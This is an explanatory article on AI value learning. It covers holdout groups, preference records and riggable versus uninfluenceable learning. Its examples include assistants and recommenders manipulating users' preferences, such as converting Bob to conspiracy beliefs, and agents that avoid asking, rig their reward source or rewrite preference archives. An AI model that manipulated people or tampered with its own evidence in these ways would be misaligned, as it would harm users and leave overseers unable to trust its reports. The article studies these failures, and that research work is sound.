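# Holdout populations and preference records as safeguards of evidence about human values

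## Why evidence about human values can be lost

A holdout population is a group of people, preferably chosen at random, from whom researchers or a company withhold a technology so that the group can serve as a comparison. A preference record is a dated store of people's choices, ratings or stated values from before they met the technology. Both are common in product testing and survey research. They may also help AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, by preserving evidence about human values that an AI system would otherwise alter while learning from it. Judgements that people reach after balanced information and discussion can serve the same purpose.

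Evidence about human values is needed for value learning, which means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or statements so that an AI system can act on it. The result is usually a reward function, a formal rule that scores outcomes and represents what a person or system wants. Engineers can also write a reward function by hand. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues explained in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) that this is like designing the scoring function of a game, and that the system may find a simple, unintended behaviour that scores highly. This problem has led to a trend towards learning the rule from people. But a system that acts on its reward function while still learning it can manipulate the person who supplies the feedback to raise its score, which is not possible with a hand-written rule.

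Even without manipulation, inferring people's values from their behaviour is unreliable. Inverse reinforcement learning is a well-known family of methods for doing this. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *questions about value lock in paternalism and empowerment*, notes the main difficulty: people do not reliably act in ways that achieve their goals, and an observer who assumes nothing about their rationality cannot derive their values from what they do. For example, someone who eats crisps every evening may love them or may be failing to stop.

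### One set of orders, two histories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an AI assistant influencing its user. Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. In one version, engineers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it found that soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It therefore soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied.

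Suppose a new version of the assistant then tries to learn Alice's tastes from her last three months of orders. It finds that she ordered burgers four nights a week and rated them highly. Alice may always have wanted this food and never cared much about her diet, or she may have wanted to change and been talked out of it by the assistant. The orders would be the same either way. Kanwal and Tran (2026) make the general point in *Constructive Alignment* that an alignment method that looks only at whether a system satisfies expressed preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that obtain compliance by shaping what people come to want.

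Bayes' rule makes the difficulty exact. Write C for the constant-taste history, I for the induced-taste history and D for the recent orders. Then

P(I | D) / P(C | D) = [P(I) / P(C)] × [P(D | I) / P(D | C)].

If both histories predict the orders equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the orders leave the odds unchanged, as would another thousand of the same kind. Alice's original request can change the odds. Suppose a person who never cared about her diet would make such a request with probability 0.1, and a person who wanted to change would make it with probability 0.8 (figures invented for illustration). That one message shifts even odds to 8 to 1 in favour of the induced-taste history. If the company deletes messages after ninety days, the odds return to even, and observing Alice today cannot change them, however long it continues.

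Systems can shape people's tastes by accident, but Carroll and colleagues give a toy case in which doing so is the optimal policy. A system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. He rates the first exposure at −100 and, once he believes, rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after the second step and positive from the third, so its best policy over three or more steps is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues offer this as a proof that such failures can exist, and the numbers do not describe a real product.

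Some evidence from real users suggests that what people do can diverge from what they value as they are exposed to AI. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at Britain's AI Security Institute, reported longitudinal studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A learner that measured value by demand would have raised its estimate of the companionship's value as people's enjoyment fell.

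### A changed preference and a missing observation

Bob's change is reversible. In the model, he returns to his original state whenever the system does nothing, so anyone who doubts his new tastes can check them by switching the system off. Carroll and colleagues also analyse settings in which no later action can restore a person's original reward function once the system has changed it. Switching the system off can't reveal the original reward function in those settings, so only an observation from before the change can help.

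A lasting change in what people want is different from a lasting loss of evidence about it, and either can occur without the other. Alice's interest in healthy food may never come back, but if somebody kept her request, it still shows what she once wanted. The assistant may also have had no effect on her, but nobody can show this if her earlier views weren't recorded and everyone like her uses the same assistant. Without earlier records or non-users for comparison, neither the company nor its critics can show whether the assistant did harm.

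Reversible changes also cause problems, though smaller ones. If Alice stops using the assistant and goes back to eating salads, an observer learns what she wants after a year with the assistant and a month without it. That may match what she wanted at the start, but the observer can't check without evidence from that time.

Carroll and colleagues point out that periodic retraining on fresh data may not repair the loss. A person whose preferences the system has already changed can express the new preferences again, and the system then learns the effects of its own influence as though they were facts about the person. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a milder version of the problem, in which developers who train on naive customer feedback will tend to build systems that flatter users' existing beliefs and lock in their misconceptions, even if the developers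 do not intend to persuade anyone.

### Three safeguards, three questions

A preference record is evidence of what people valued before exposure. It covers the same individuals whose later behaviour is in doubt, but someone has to make it before the exposure, because earlier preferences can't be surveyed afterwards. It also preserves only people's answers to particular questions, which are an incomplete guide to their values. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research showing that these answers depend on the form of the question. People favour a medical treatment when researchers describe its results as survival rates and turn against it when they describe the same results as death rates, and stated preferences vary with whether people choose, rate or price the options.

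A holdout is instead used to estimate the inaction baseline, which is how people's preferences would have developed by now if the AI system had done nothing. Under the definition given by Carroll and colleagues, a system influences a person's reward function if the probability distribution over that function's future course differs from the distribution under inaction. Nobody can observe both courses in one person, so a random group of unexposed people stands in for the missing one. The answer therefore holds for the group and not for Alice in particular.

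The designers of a holdout also have to define "nothing". For social media, Carroll and colleagues list several baselines that researchers have used, including a reverse chronological feed, a different recommender system, random recommendations and no platform at all. Each is a different counterfactual, and a holdout provides evidence only about the one its designers chose.

Deliberative elicitation means gathering people's judgements after they have received balanced information and discussed the question. It estimates what they endorse on reflection. It does not strictly require people unexposed to a technology, so it is the only one of the three that remains available after the technology has reached everyone. However, the technology may already have influenced the participants' judgements.

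These three sources correspond roughly to three of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. The record resembles "initial reward", which scores everything by the person's preferences at the outset. The holdout resembles "natural shifts reward", which uses the preferences people would have had if the system had not acted. Deliberation is distantly related to "privileged reward", which uses a single reward function that someone has judged correct. One of their examples is coherent extrapolated volition, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A weekend of discussion among citizens falls far short of that standard. Carroll and colleagues find faults in all eight objectives even when the preferences are fully known, so having the evidence does not settle which preferences a system should follow.

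The three answers can differ with no error in any of them. Imagine that people rate the importance of home cooking from 0 to 10, and that the averages, again invented, come out as follows:

| Group | When | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Future users of the assistant (record) | January, before exposure | 8 |
| Users of the assistant | December | 3 |
| Random holdout without the assistant | December | 6 |
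| Users after information and discussion | December | 7 |

The users' rating fell by 5 points. Random assignment makes it reasonable to assume that the holdout also began at about 8. The holdout's rating fell by 2 over the same months, so the assistant accounts for the other 3 points of the users' fall. An analyst with only the record would attribute all 5 points to the assistant. With only the holdout, an analyst would get the assistant's effect right but wouldn't know that people used to care more. The rating of 7 after the discussion is not an estimate of either earlier figure, because the discussion gave people information and arguments they didn't have in January or December.

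A fall of 2 points without any assistant is plausible. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that preferences shift with age, economic security, hunger and scarcity, and that choosing something can make people like it more. The instruments used to measure preferences can also differ. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) cites 2024 work by Kirk and colleagues, who found that the preferences people revealed in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in an earlier survey. The models may have influenced people's preferences, but a survey and a conversation may also draw out different things from a person who hasn't changed.

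Combining sources of evidence narrows the possible explanations for a change in ratings. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants rated options before and after interacting with one of several kinds of AI agent. Initial ratings were similar across the groups. Participants who then met manipulative agents lowered their ratings of the best options and raised their ratings of harmful ones. The researchers could detect this shift because they had the earlier ratings, and they could link it to manipulation by comparing the groups.

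### Who has proposed them

There are few explicit proposals to keep holdouts or preference records for the sake of value learning, and the nearest ones are mostly theoretical. Carroll and colleagues present the natural-shifts idea as an objective for an algorithm to maximise, and trace it to two 2022 papers, one by Carroll with other co-authors and one by Farquhar and colleagues. The objective depends on what people would want without the system. Carroll and colleagues assume this is known in their analysis, but concede that in practice someone would have to learn it. Armstrong and colleagues propose a "counterfactual" method for making any learning process uninfluenceable, so that the system discovers facts about the right reward function and cannot alter them by its own actions.

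Kanwal and Tran come closer to a measurement. They would restrict an AI system to policies that keep people's expected preferences near those under a baseline policy, limiting both the divergence at each step and its total over time. Enforcing either limit requires knowing how preferences develop under the baseline, and a holdout is an obvious way to find out. Kanwal and Tran do not settle what the baseline should be. They suggest that minimal intervention may suit some contexts, while in education the right comparison may be a human tutor.

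*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) makes the most practical suggestions. It recommends surveys inside platforms, structured prompts and deliberative instruments to bring out the longer-term values that behavioural traces obscure. Because preferences may drift, it also calls for studies that follow people over time rather than single snapshots. These recommendations amount to a case for preference records and deliberative elicitation, but they are intended to improve research on platforms and their governance. An archive for future AI systems to learn from would need more.

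Forum discussion has concentrated on other remedies. *Risks from AI persuasion* recommends limiting the time people spend with AI, labelling or banning manipulative systems, and not fine-tuning on naive customer feedback. These measures would reduce AI's influence but would not preserve a sample of human judgement free of it. There is also some wariness of preserving values at all. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a theory of human values* objected to a scheme that would settle each person's final preferences by their own meta-preferences (preferences about which preferences to have), because many people's meta-preferences seem terrible and the scheme would lock them in too early. This objection has force against a system that must obey an old record for ever, but much less against keeping the record, since a society can consult evidence of its earlier values and still decide to depart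 from them.

Most of the available evidence therefore comes from studies with other purposes. Platforms withhold features to measure their effect on the business, persuasion researchers record opinions to detect changes in them, and governments convene citizens to get advice on policy. Economists have paid people to leave social media to estimate its effect on their welfare. According to Kanwal and Tran's summary of one such experiment before the 2018 American election, people who lost access to Facebook consumed less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. This is good evidence that researchers can create a comparison group after a technology has spread, and that exposure had been affecting the people in that group. It is weaker evidence about values, because polarisation and well-being do not measure what people want.

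## When a learning system can change its own evidence

If Alice's assistant can change her answers, it won't work to tell it to treat them as evidence of a fixed fact, the way a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. Armstrong and colleagues derive mathematical conditions that distinguish a system that learns what its goals should be from one that can influence what it is told.

Learning a fact and manipulating it can look alike. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety researchers), gives the example of a coin that someone has tossed and left on a rock. A visitor can reach the coin in an hour and has to predict which side will show an hour after that. Before the visit, the right probability for heads is one half. Learning usually means that the visitor looks at the coin and becomes certain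 of the answer. But the visitor becomes just as certain by picking up the coin and setting it to heads.

### A child asks a parent

In the paper's running example, a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and takes the answer as final. The child stands for an AI agent, and the answer fixes its reward function as either R_B, which rewards becoming a banker, or R_D, which rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so Armstrong and colleagues set R_B at 10 and R_D at 1 whatever happens. An agent that maximises reward therefore does better if the parent says "banker".

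A learning process is riggable if the agent can push its expected result towards a particular reward function by choosing how to act, and unriggable if it can't. The process is uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions cannot change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still influence some unriggable processes.

The child's rule of asking a parent and believing the answer can fall under any of these headings, depending on what the parents would say. Write BD for the world in which the mother would say banker and the father doctor, and BB, DB and DD for the other combinations. Then

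P(banker | ask the mother) = P(BB) + P(BD)

P(banker | ask the father) = P(BB) + P(DB).

The child can rig the result unless these are equal, which requires P(BD) = P(DB), as the post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree; BB and DD are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
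| All four worlds are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD is certain | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one shows the child which world it lives in. If BD is certain, the child picks its career by picking a parent, which Armstrong and colleagues remark is not really learning. The problem is less obvious when the four worlds are equally likely, because the child cannot raise the chance of "banker" above one half. But if the parents disagree, its choice of parent still determines the answer, and no fact about the world made either answer correct beforehand.

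In symbols, let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, π its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions), μ the environment, and ξ the agent's prior beliefs about which environment it is in. A learning process ρ gives a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each reward function R after each history. The average reward function after h is e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R. The process is unriggable if, for every partial history g, the sum

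Σ_h P(h | g, π, ξ) e(h)

has the same value for every policy π. It is uninfluenceable if there is some η, a distribution over reward functions for each environment, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

On the right-hand side, the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in, and the environment determines the reward function. With four equally likely worlds, no η satisfies this equation, because η would have to give both R_B and R_D probability 1 in BD. If the mother says banker, BB and BD remain possible and the child is certain of R_B, so η must give R_B probability 1 in BD. If the father says doctor, BD and DD remain possible and the child is certain of R_D, so η must give R_D probability 1 in BD as well.

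An unriggable learning process can still lead to very bad behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide its colour, and it will be rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. With or without the swap, the agent is equally likely to be rewarded for a White win or a Black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

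Unriggability is also easily lost when it depends on a coincidence. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that if the child finds one parent's diary, P(BD) and P(DB) will probably stop being equal, and the child can then rig the result. This would not happen if the parents had agreed on an answer in advance, because the diary would change the child's expectations of both parents equally.

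Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The counterpart leads to the same behaviour as the original, but the rewards it assigns can be peculiar. For the child with four equally likely worlds, it assigns 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D to the world where both parents favour banking, which neither parent would recommend. The formal property therefore guarantees that the agent is learning about some fact, but does not guarantee that anyone cares about that fact.

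Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose an action that gives less reward under every reward function it is considering. Suppose BD is certain, and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The agent still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 under R_B, whereas asking the father would give it only 1 under R_D. But asking the father gives more reward under either function: 10 rather than 9 under R_B, and 1 rather than 0 under R_D. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses such an action.

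### The agent that avoids asking

Armstrong and colleagues ran the example in a gridworld, a small simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. Money lies just north of the starting square and a stethoscope just south of it. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under R_B, reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under R_D, and every move subtracts 0.1 under both. Until the agent asks a parent, each reward function has a probability of one half. The agents learned by trial and error, and the researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times.

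They compared two designs. A standard agent's reward function changes when a parent answers. A counterfactual agent uses the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy, here walking east to the mother. So for the counterfactual agent, the right career is whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asks her.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own estimate | Standard agent, true reward | Counterfactual agent |
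|---|---|---|---|
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The case where both parents favour medicine matters most for evidence about values. If the standard agent asks, R_D becomes its reward function and it can earn less than 1. If it never asks, it keeps a weight of ½ on each reward function, and walking straight to the money is worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by its own estimate. So it avoids asking, even though the answer is certain. The correct reward function is R_D, under which the money is worth nothing, so the agent actually gets −0.1. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the stethoscope and gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. An assistant built on the standard pattern could likewise score better by never asking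 Alice whether she still wants to eat well.

When the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the standard agent walks to the mother and back to get an answer that was already certain, which lowers its reward by 0.4. When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, it asks the father because he is nearer, and then pursues the wrong career whenever he and the mother disagree.

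That last comparison depends on the researchers' choice to grade both agents by the mother's answer, which they count as correct because the default policy leads to her. If the default had led to the father, the standard agent would have truly earned its 5.2. The −0.1 does not depend on this choice, because both parents would have said doctor. The board is tiny, and the agents could practise on it as often as they needed. The experiment shows that an ordinary-looking learning rule can reward an agent for staying ignorant, but it does not show how often this happens in real products.

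### What was in the envelope

Another of the paper's examples shows the counterfactual method more clearly. Suppose someone tells a new agent to maximise the reward that a person wrote in an envelope an hour ago. If the agent follows this instruction properly, its learning is uninfluenceable, because it can't change what the person has already written. If the instruction refers instead to the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the message itself. If it refers to the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the process is again uninfluenceable. The agent can still write a message, but that message isn't evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

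The general construction takes any learning process ρ, fixes a default policy π, and asks what the process would have concluded under that policy:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

The histories on the right come from the default policy, not the agent's actual behavior, so the answer depends only on the environment. One possible default is to leave the agent switched off.

A preference record is like the envelope from an hour ago, and a holdout is meant to estimate what people would have put in the envelope without the agent. This comparison is an interpretation, since Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss archives or control groups. Ordinary learning from users looks more like the envelope the agent can write in.

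An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable agents*, starts from the case in which all uncertainty about the correct reward function comes from uncertainty about the initial state of the world. A preference record closely matches this case if people complete it before anyone switches the system on, because it is then part of that initial state. But the record is only a description of what Alice wanted in January. No later action can change what she wanted, though an assistant with access to the database could delete or edit the file. An assistant whose goal is to satisfy what Alice wanted in January has nothing to gain by editing the file, but one whose goal is to satisfy whatever the file contains can rewrite it, which makes the process riggable. Software that simply reads the file and obeys it is riggable in this way, so the company has to keep the archive where the assistant cannot write to it.

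Nobody can open the counterfactual envelope, because the agent is already on, but a holdout provides a substitute that people can observe. For example, a company could give the assistant to a random half of its customers and later ask all of them what they want. The answers from the other half are a sample of what customers would have said without the assistant. The substitute is imperfect because the people in a holdout live among others who use the assistant, whereas in the thought experiment the agent is off for everybody.

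### Ten answers and a million answers

A hypothetical example shows how informative a few uninfluenced answers can be. Suppose that either everyone in a population truly values A or everyone truly values B, and that the two possibilities are initially equally likely. People the system has not influenced state their true value 80% of the time. People it has influenced say A 90% of the time, regardless of their true value.

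The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 if an influenced person says A, and 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 if they say B. As with Alice's orders, these answers don't change the odds, even if we collect a million of them.

An uninfluenced answer of B is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as likely if people truly value B, and an uninfluenced answer of A is 4 times as likely if they truly value A. If the answers are independent, b answers of B and a answers of A give odds of 4^(b − a) to 1 for B. Ten answers, eight of them B, give

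4^(8 − 2) = 4^6 = 4,096 to 1,

or a probability of about 99.98%. A sample of ten can mislead, but not often. If people truly value B, A will outnumber B in about 0.6% of such samples, and the two will tie in another 2.6%.

These odds depend on the ten answers being independent. Suppose the ten people are five couples, and in each couple one partner repeats the other's answer. The eight answers of B then count as four pieces of evidence and the two answers of A as one, so the odds fall to 4^3, or 64 to 1. If the system had influenced some of the ten, their answers would also count for less.

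The analyst also has to know which answers came from which group. Someone who treats ten influenced answers, nine of them A, as if they were uninfluenced will calculate odds of 4^8, or 65,536 to 1, in favour of A, and this will tend to happen even when people truly value B. Adding the holdout's answers does not fix the problem. If a hundred influenced answers, ninety of them A, are pooled with the ten from the holdout, the total is 92 answers of A and 18 of B, and the same calculation gives odds of 4^74 to 1 for A. A company that runs a holdout but then trains on everybody's data together loses the benefit of the holdout.

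A likelihood ratio of exactly 1 is an extreme case. Suppose influenced people say A 90% of the time if they truly value A and 85% of the time if they truly value B. A large sample would then help distinguish the two cases, since 10,000 answers should include about 9,000 of A in the first case and 8,500 in the second. But the analyst would have to know both rates to within a few percentage points. The natural way to learn them is to study influenced people whose true values are known from some other source, which again requires a record or a holdout.

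Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about biased users. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success, and misperceives some of the outcomes. The user sees a success as a success with fixed probability u, and a failure as a success with fixed probability v. An option with a true success rate of m therefore appears to have a rate of um + v(1 − m). If u is 0.9 and v is 0.3, an option that works half the time seems to work 60% of the time. An unbiased user whose options actually work at the apparent rates will make the same choices with the same probabilities. An observer who sees only the choices can never tell the two users apart, because no number of choices changes the odds that the user is biased. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, none of the classifiers they tried did better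 than chance.

The bias in this model is a fixed trait of the user, not something an AI system has caused, so the theorem is only a parallel to Alice's case. In both, however, two explanations predict identical behaviour. Biechy and colleagues propose telling the explanations apart by making a favoured option fail several times in a row and watching whether the user gives it up. In simulations, this worked for confirmation bias, in which users discount bad news about options they already believe in, and took between 16 and 27 rounds. Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 forced failures would be far too disruptive for real users, and they did not try the test on people. Records and holdouts do not require forced failures. For the fixed-rate bias, Biechy and colleagues show that the test provides no information when v is 0, and they leave open which interventions would work when v is higher,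 as in the example above.

### Keeping the source out of reach

All of this assumes that the system cannot affect the source. Small changes in what a system can do may break that assumption. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that controls access to the private part of a forum and earns reward for admitting users who know the password. (Wireheading means obtaining reward by tampering with the process that produces it.) If the bot can send only one fixed message asking for the password, it learns whether each user knows it. If it can send any message, its best strategy is to tell everyone the password and then let them in. A conversational assistant can send any message, so the preferences it collects by chatting with users are much weaker evidence than answers to a fixed question that reaches people some other way.

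A system that can choose which source to consult can also affect the result without altering any source. For example, a company might hold surveys from 2019 and 2023 and let the system decide which one to use. If the surveys disagree and the system can predict what each contains, it can determine the result by choosing between them, even though it cannot change either one. To prevent this, the company would have to specify the survey in advance.

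Whether a process is uninfluenceable depends on the agent's prior, so an agent can meet the definition simply because its prior excludes every world in which it influences the source. A critic who commented on *Learning and manipulating learning* warns that if people's answers can clearly be influenced, a prior that rules this out is a strange assumption and may make the agent behave unsafely or very inefficiently. The critic would constrain the real environment first and rely on the agent's prior only as a fallback. A sealed archive and a randomly chosen group without access to the system are both constraints on the real environment.

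The same critic thinks the mathematical approach is probably a dead end. Suppose the designers fix the reward function in advance as the amount that a human teacher smiles. The agent cannot change this reward function, so its learning is uninfluenceable in the formal sense, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. This seems to be a correct objection to relying on uninfluenceable learning for safety in general, but it is a weaker objection to protecting evidence. A record of what the teacher wanted would not stop the agent, but it would let other people show that the teacher had never asked to be drugged.

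"Asking" also needs an exact definition, because the system can exploit a loose one. Armstrong and colleagues note that a rule such as asking a parent has to specify what counts as asking and who counts as a parent, which could require solving the symbol grounding problem (how a system's symbols get connected to the things they stand for). *Learning and manipulating learning* adapts the riddle of two guards, one truthful and one lying. An AI system has to find out whether humans prefer cake or death, and it will accept the truthful guard's answer once it has identified that guard with 99% confidence. Suppose its confidence is 98%, the expected answer is "cake", and death would be much easier to provide. Its best move is to stop investigating, or to take control of the guard and force the answer "death". A rule for consulting a holdout could have the same flaw. If the system must adopt the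 holdout's answer once 1,000 people have replied, it may gain by keeping the number at 999.

The hardest condition to accept is the limit on later revision. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process humans can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, because the system may influence the people who modify it. The designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance. But people have good reasons to want changes later, for instance if they discover that a survey question was misleading or that the sample left out part of the population. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be "almost unriggable" while being easier to specify and modify. One partial remedy is to freeze the raw answers and let people revise only the rules for using them. The system could still influence those revisions, but anyone who suspected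 this could check them against the original answers.

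## Which preferences to follow once they are preserved

Suppose a company has stored Alice's January answers about her preferences where the assistant can't edit them, and has withheld the assistant from a random group of customers. By December, the company knows what she wanted in January, can estimate what customers like her would want now without the assistant, and can see what she asks for today. These three differ, and the assistant has to choose which to follow when it orders her dinner.

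### A reward function that changes

Carroll and colleagues study this choice with a model called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of a learning agent, the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add a second variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state. It includes anything that affects how the person rates events, so beliefs and moods count as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change θ just as they change the world:

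T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The function r(θ, t) is the reward that a person in state θ would give to what happens at step t, whether or not the person is in that state at the time. For example, Bob, who has never believed a conspiracy theory, can say how he would rate a system that fed conspiracy theories to a future Bob who believed them.

Let π_noop be the policy of always doing nothing, and ξ^θ the sequence of the person's states over time. In these symbols, the inaction baseline is P(ξ^θ | π_noop), and a policy π influences the person's reward function if

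P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).

This definition is broad enough to include accidental effects and good ones. An assistant that talks Bob out of a conspiracy theory he picked up elsewhere has influenced him too. The definition also compares whole distributions. If an assistant makes half its users keener on meat and the other half less keen by the same amount, it has influenced them, because the distribution changes even though the average doesn't. The limits on preference change that Kanwal and Tran propose would not detect this influence, because they compare expected preferences. A holdout study that reported only the difference between group averages would not detect it either.

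Bob's full set of ratings looks like this:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | +100 |

A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues call that sum real-time reward, Σ_t r(θ_t, t), and many recommender systems in effect maximise it. They also prove a more general result for settings with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

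In a second example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in the original state rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the influenced state, the same person rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions of the person prefer inaction by 5 points, but a system maximising real-time reward influences them anyway because the influenced version rates everything higher. This makes it hard to defend real-time reward by arguing that the ratings are simply right and that Bob is better off as a believer.

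### Four objectives, two Bobs

Four of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare are relevant to the safeguards. Under each objective, the system picks the policy with the highest expected total.

Initial reward follows the preference record:

Σ_t r(θ_0, t).

The appeal is that later changes in the person don't enter the score, so the system seems to have no reason to cause them.

Natural shifts reward follows what a holdout is meant to estimate:

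Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) r(θ, t).

One objective weights each possible reward function by the chance that the person would have had it by a given time without the system. This allows for changes that would have happened anyway, but it does not reward the system for helping people improve on the course they would have taken alone.

Constrained real-time reward goes back to the person's current ratings, Σ_t r(θ_t, t), but allows only policies for which

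P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop).

If the system cannot influence people, it should be safe to give them what they ask for. But almost anything useful changes people a little, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy this objective permits is to do nothing.

Privileged reward, Σ_t r(θ*, t), scores everything by one chosen state, θ*. It works well if θ* is right, but the formula doesn't show how to choose θ*.

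Over three steps, starting with Bob as he was, the totals are:

| Objective | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 30 | 100 |
| Initial reward | 30 | −300 |
| Natural shifts reward | 30 | −300 |
| Constrained real-time reward | 30 | Not allowed |
| Privileged reward, original Bob correct | 30 | −300 |
| Privileged reward, believer correct | −300 | 300 |

Both reference points protect Bob here. But suppose somebody made the record a year late, when Bob was already a believer. Initial reward now gives 300 for showing the content and −300 for stopping. If a chance event brought Bob back to his old views, the system would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, where a system unnaturally keeps a person with one reward function. They adapt the term from "value lock-in", the worry that advanced AI could fix the values of whole societies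 in place.

Lock-in doesn't require such an extreme case. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie initially approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will tend to encourage them, even if he would soon have begun to question them. They also imagine a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who at first likes only delivering finished soups. Doing a task makes the player enjoy it more, so putting a single onion in a pot raises their liking for onions from 0 to ½ on a scale of 0 to 1. A robot maximising reward according to the player's initial preferences would stop the player from touching the onion, because a player who enjoys onions will deliver fewer soups.

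Natural shifts reward does better with the late record, but only if the baseline has a fixed starting date. Without the system, believing Bob would return to his old views after one step. The best plan over three steps is therefore to show him the content once, which the believer rates at +100, and then leave him alone for two steps at +10 each. If the system instead recalculates the baseline from Bob's current state at every step, each new plan begins with the believer's ratings, so the system never stops showing him the content. A company would make a similar mistake if it drew a new holdout from its existing users every month and surveyed them straight away, because their tastes would still be the ones the product had given them.

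### The reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even though poetry wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, and his AI assistant could motivate him to start. But once he is living as a poet, he will hate it and rate each further step at −10.

An assistant that follows Derek's recorded preference will push him into poetry and keep him there, which makes him lose that preference. A system can satisfy a recorded preference without preserving it, and in this case it can satisfy the preference only by destroying it. One can also construct similar examples in which the later self is as unhappy as one likes, so there is no limit to how bad the outcome can be by his later ratings.

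A holdout doesn't help here, because Derek would have stayed idle and ambitious without the assistant. Natural shifts reward therefore uses the same ratings as the record and leads to the same advice. An assistant maximising constrained real-time reward does leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues count the push into poetry as a failure, though they accept that readers may disagree with their verdicts. It isn't obviously a failure, since Derek said he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and a friend who took him at his word might encourage him too. But the friend would presumably stop when Derek begged them to, whereas an assistant maximising initial reward would not.

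The clickbait example is a more ordinary version of the problem. A user enjoys a sensational headline at first, then becomes disillusioned with the whole feed. Without clickbait the user would never have become disillusioned, so natural shifts reward keeps scoring clickbait by the tastes of someone who hasn't yet learned to dislike it, and a system optimizing that reward recommends clickbait at every step. People in a holdout may be in the same position. The product hasn't influenced them, but they also lack the experience that taught its users to distrust it, so their opinion of its features could be less informed than the users'.

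### Estimating what people would have wanted

To use natural shifts reward, a system needs the distribution P(θ_t = θ | π_noop). In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) describe how to estimate it from the lists of items users saw and the items they chose, which platforms already have on record.

In their model, each item is a vector x and a user's preferences at time t are a vector u_t. The user's engagement with an item is u_t · x, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The method assumes that the rule linking preferences to choices is known. In the experiments, the probability that a user picks item x is proportional to its share of the list multiplied by e^(β u_t · x), so users usually choose what they like but sometimes don't. A larger β makes their choices more predictable.

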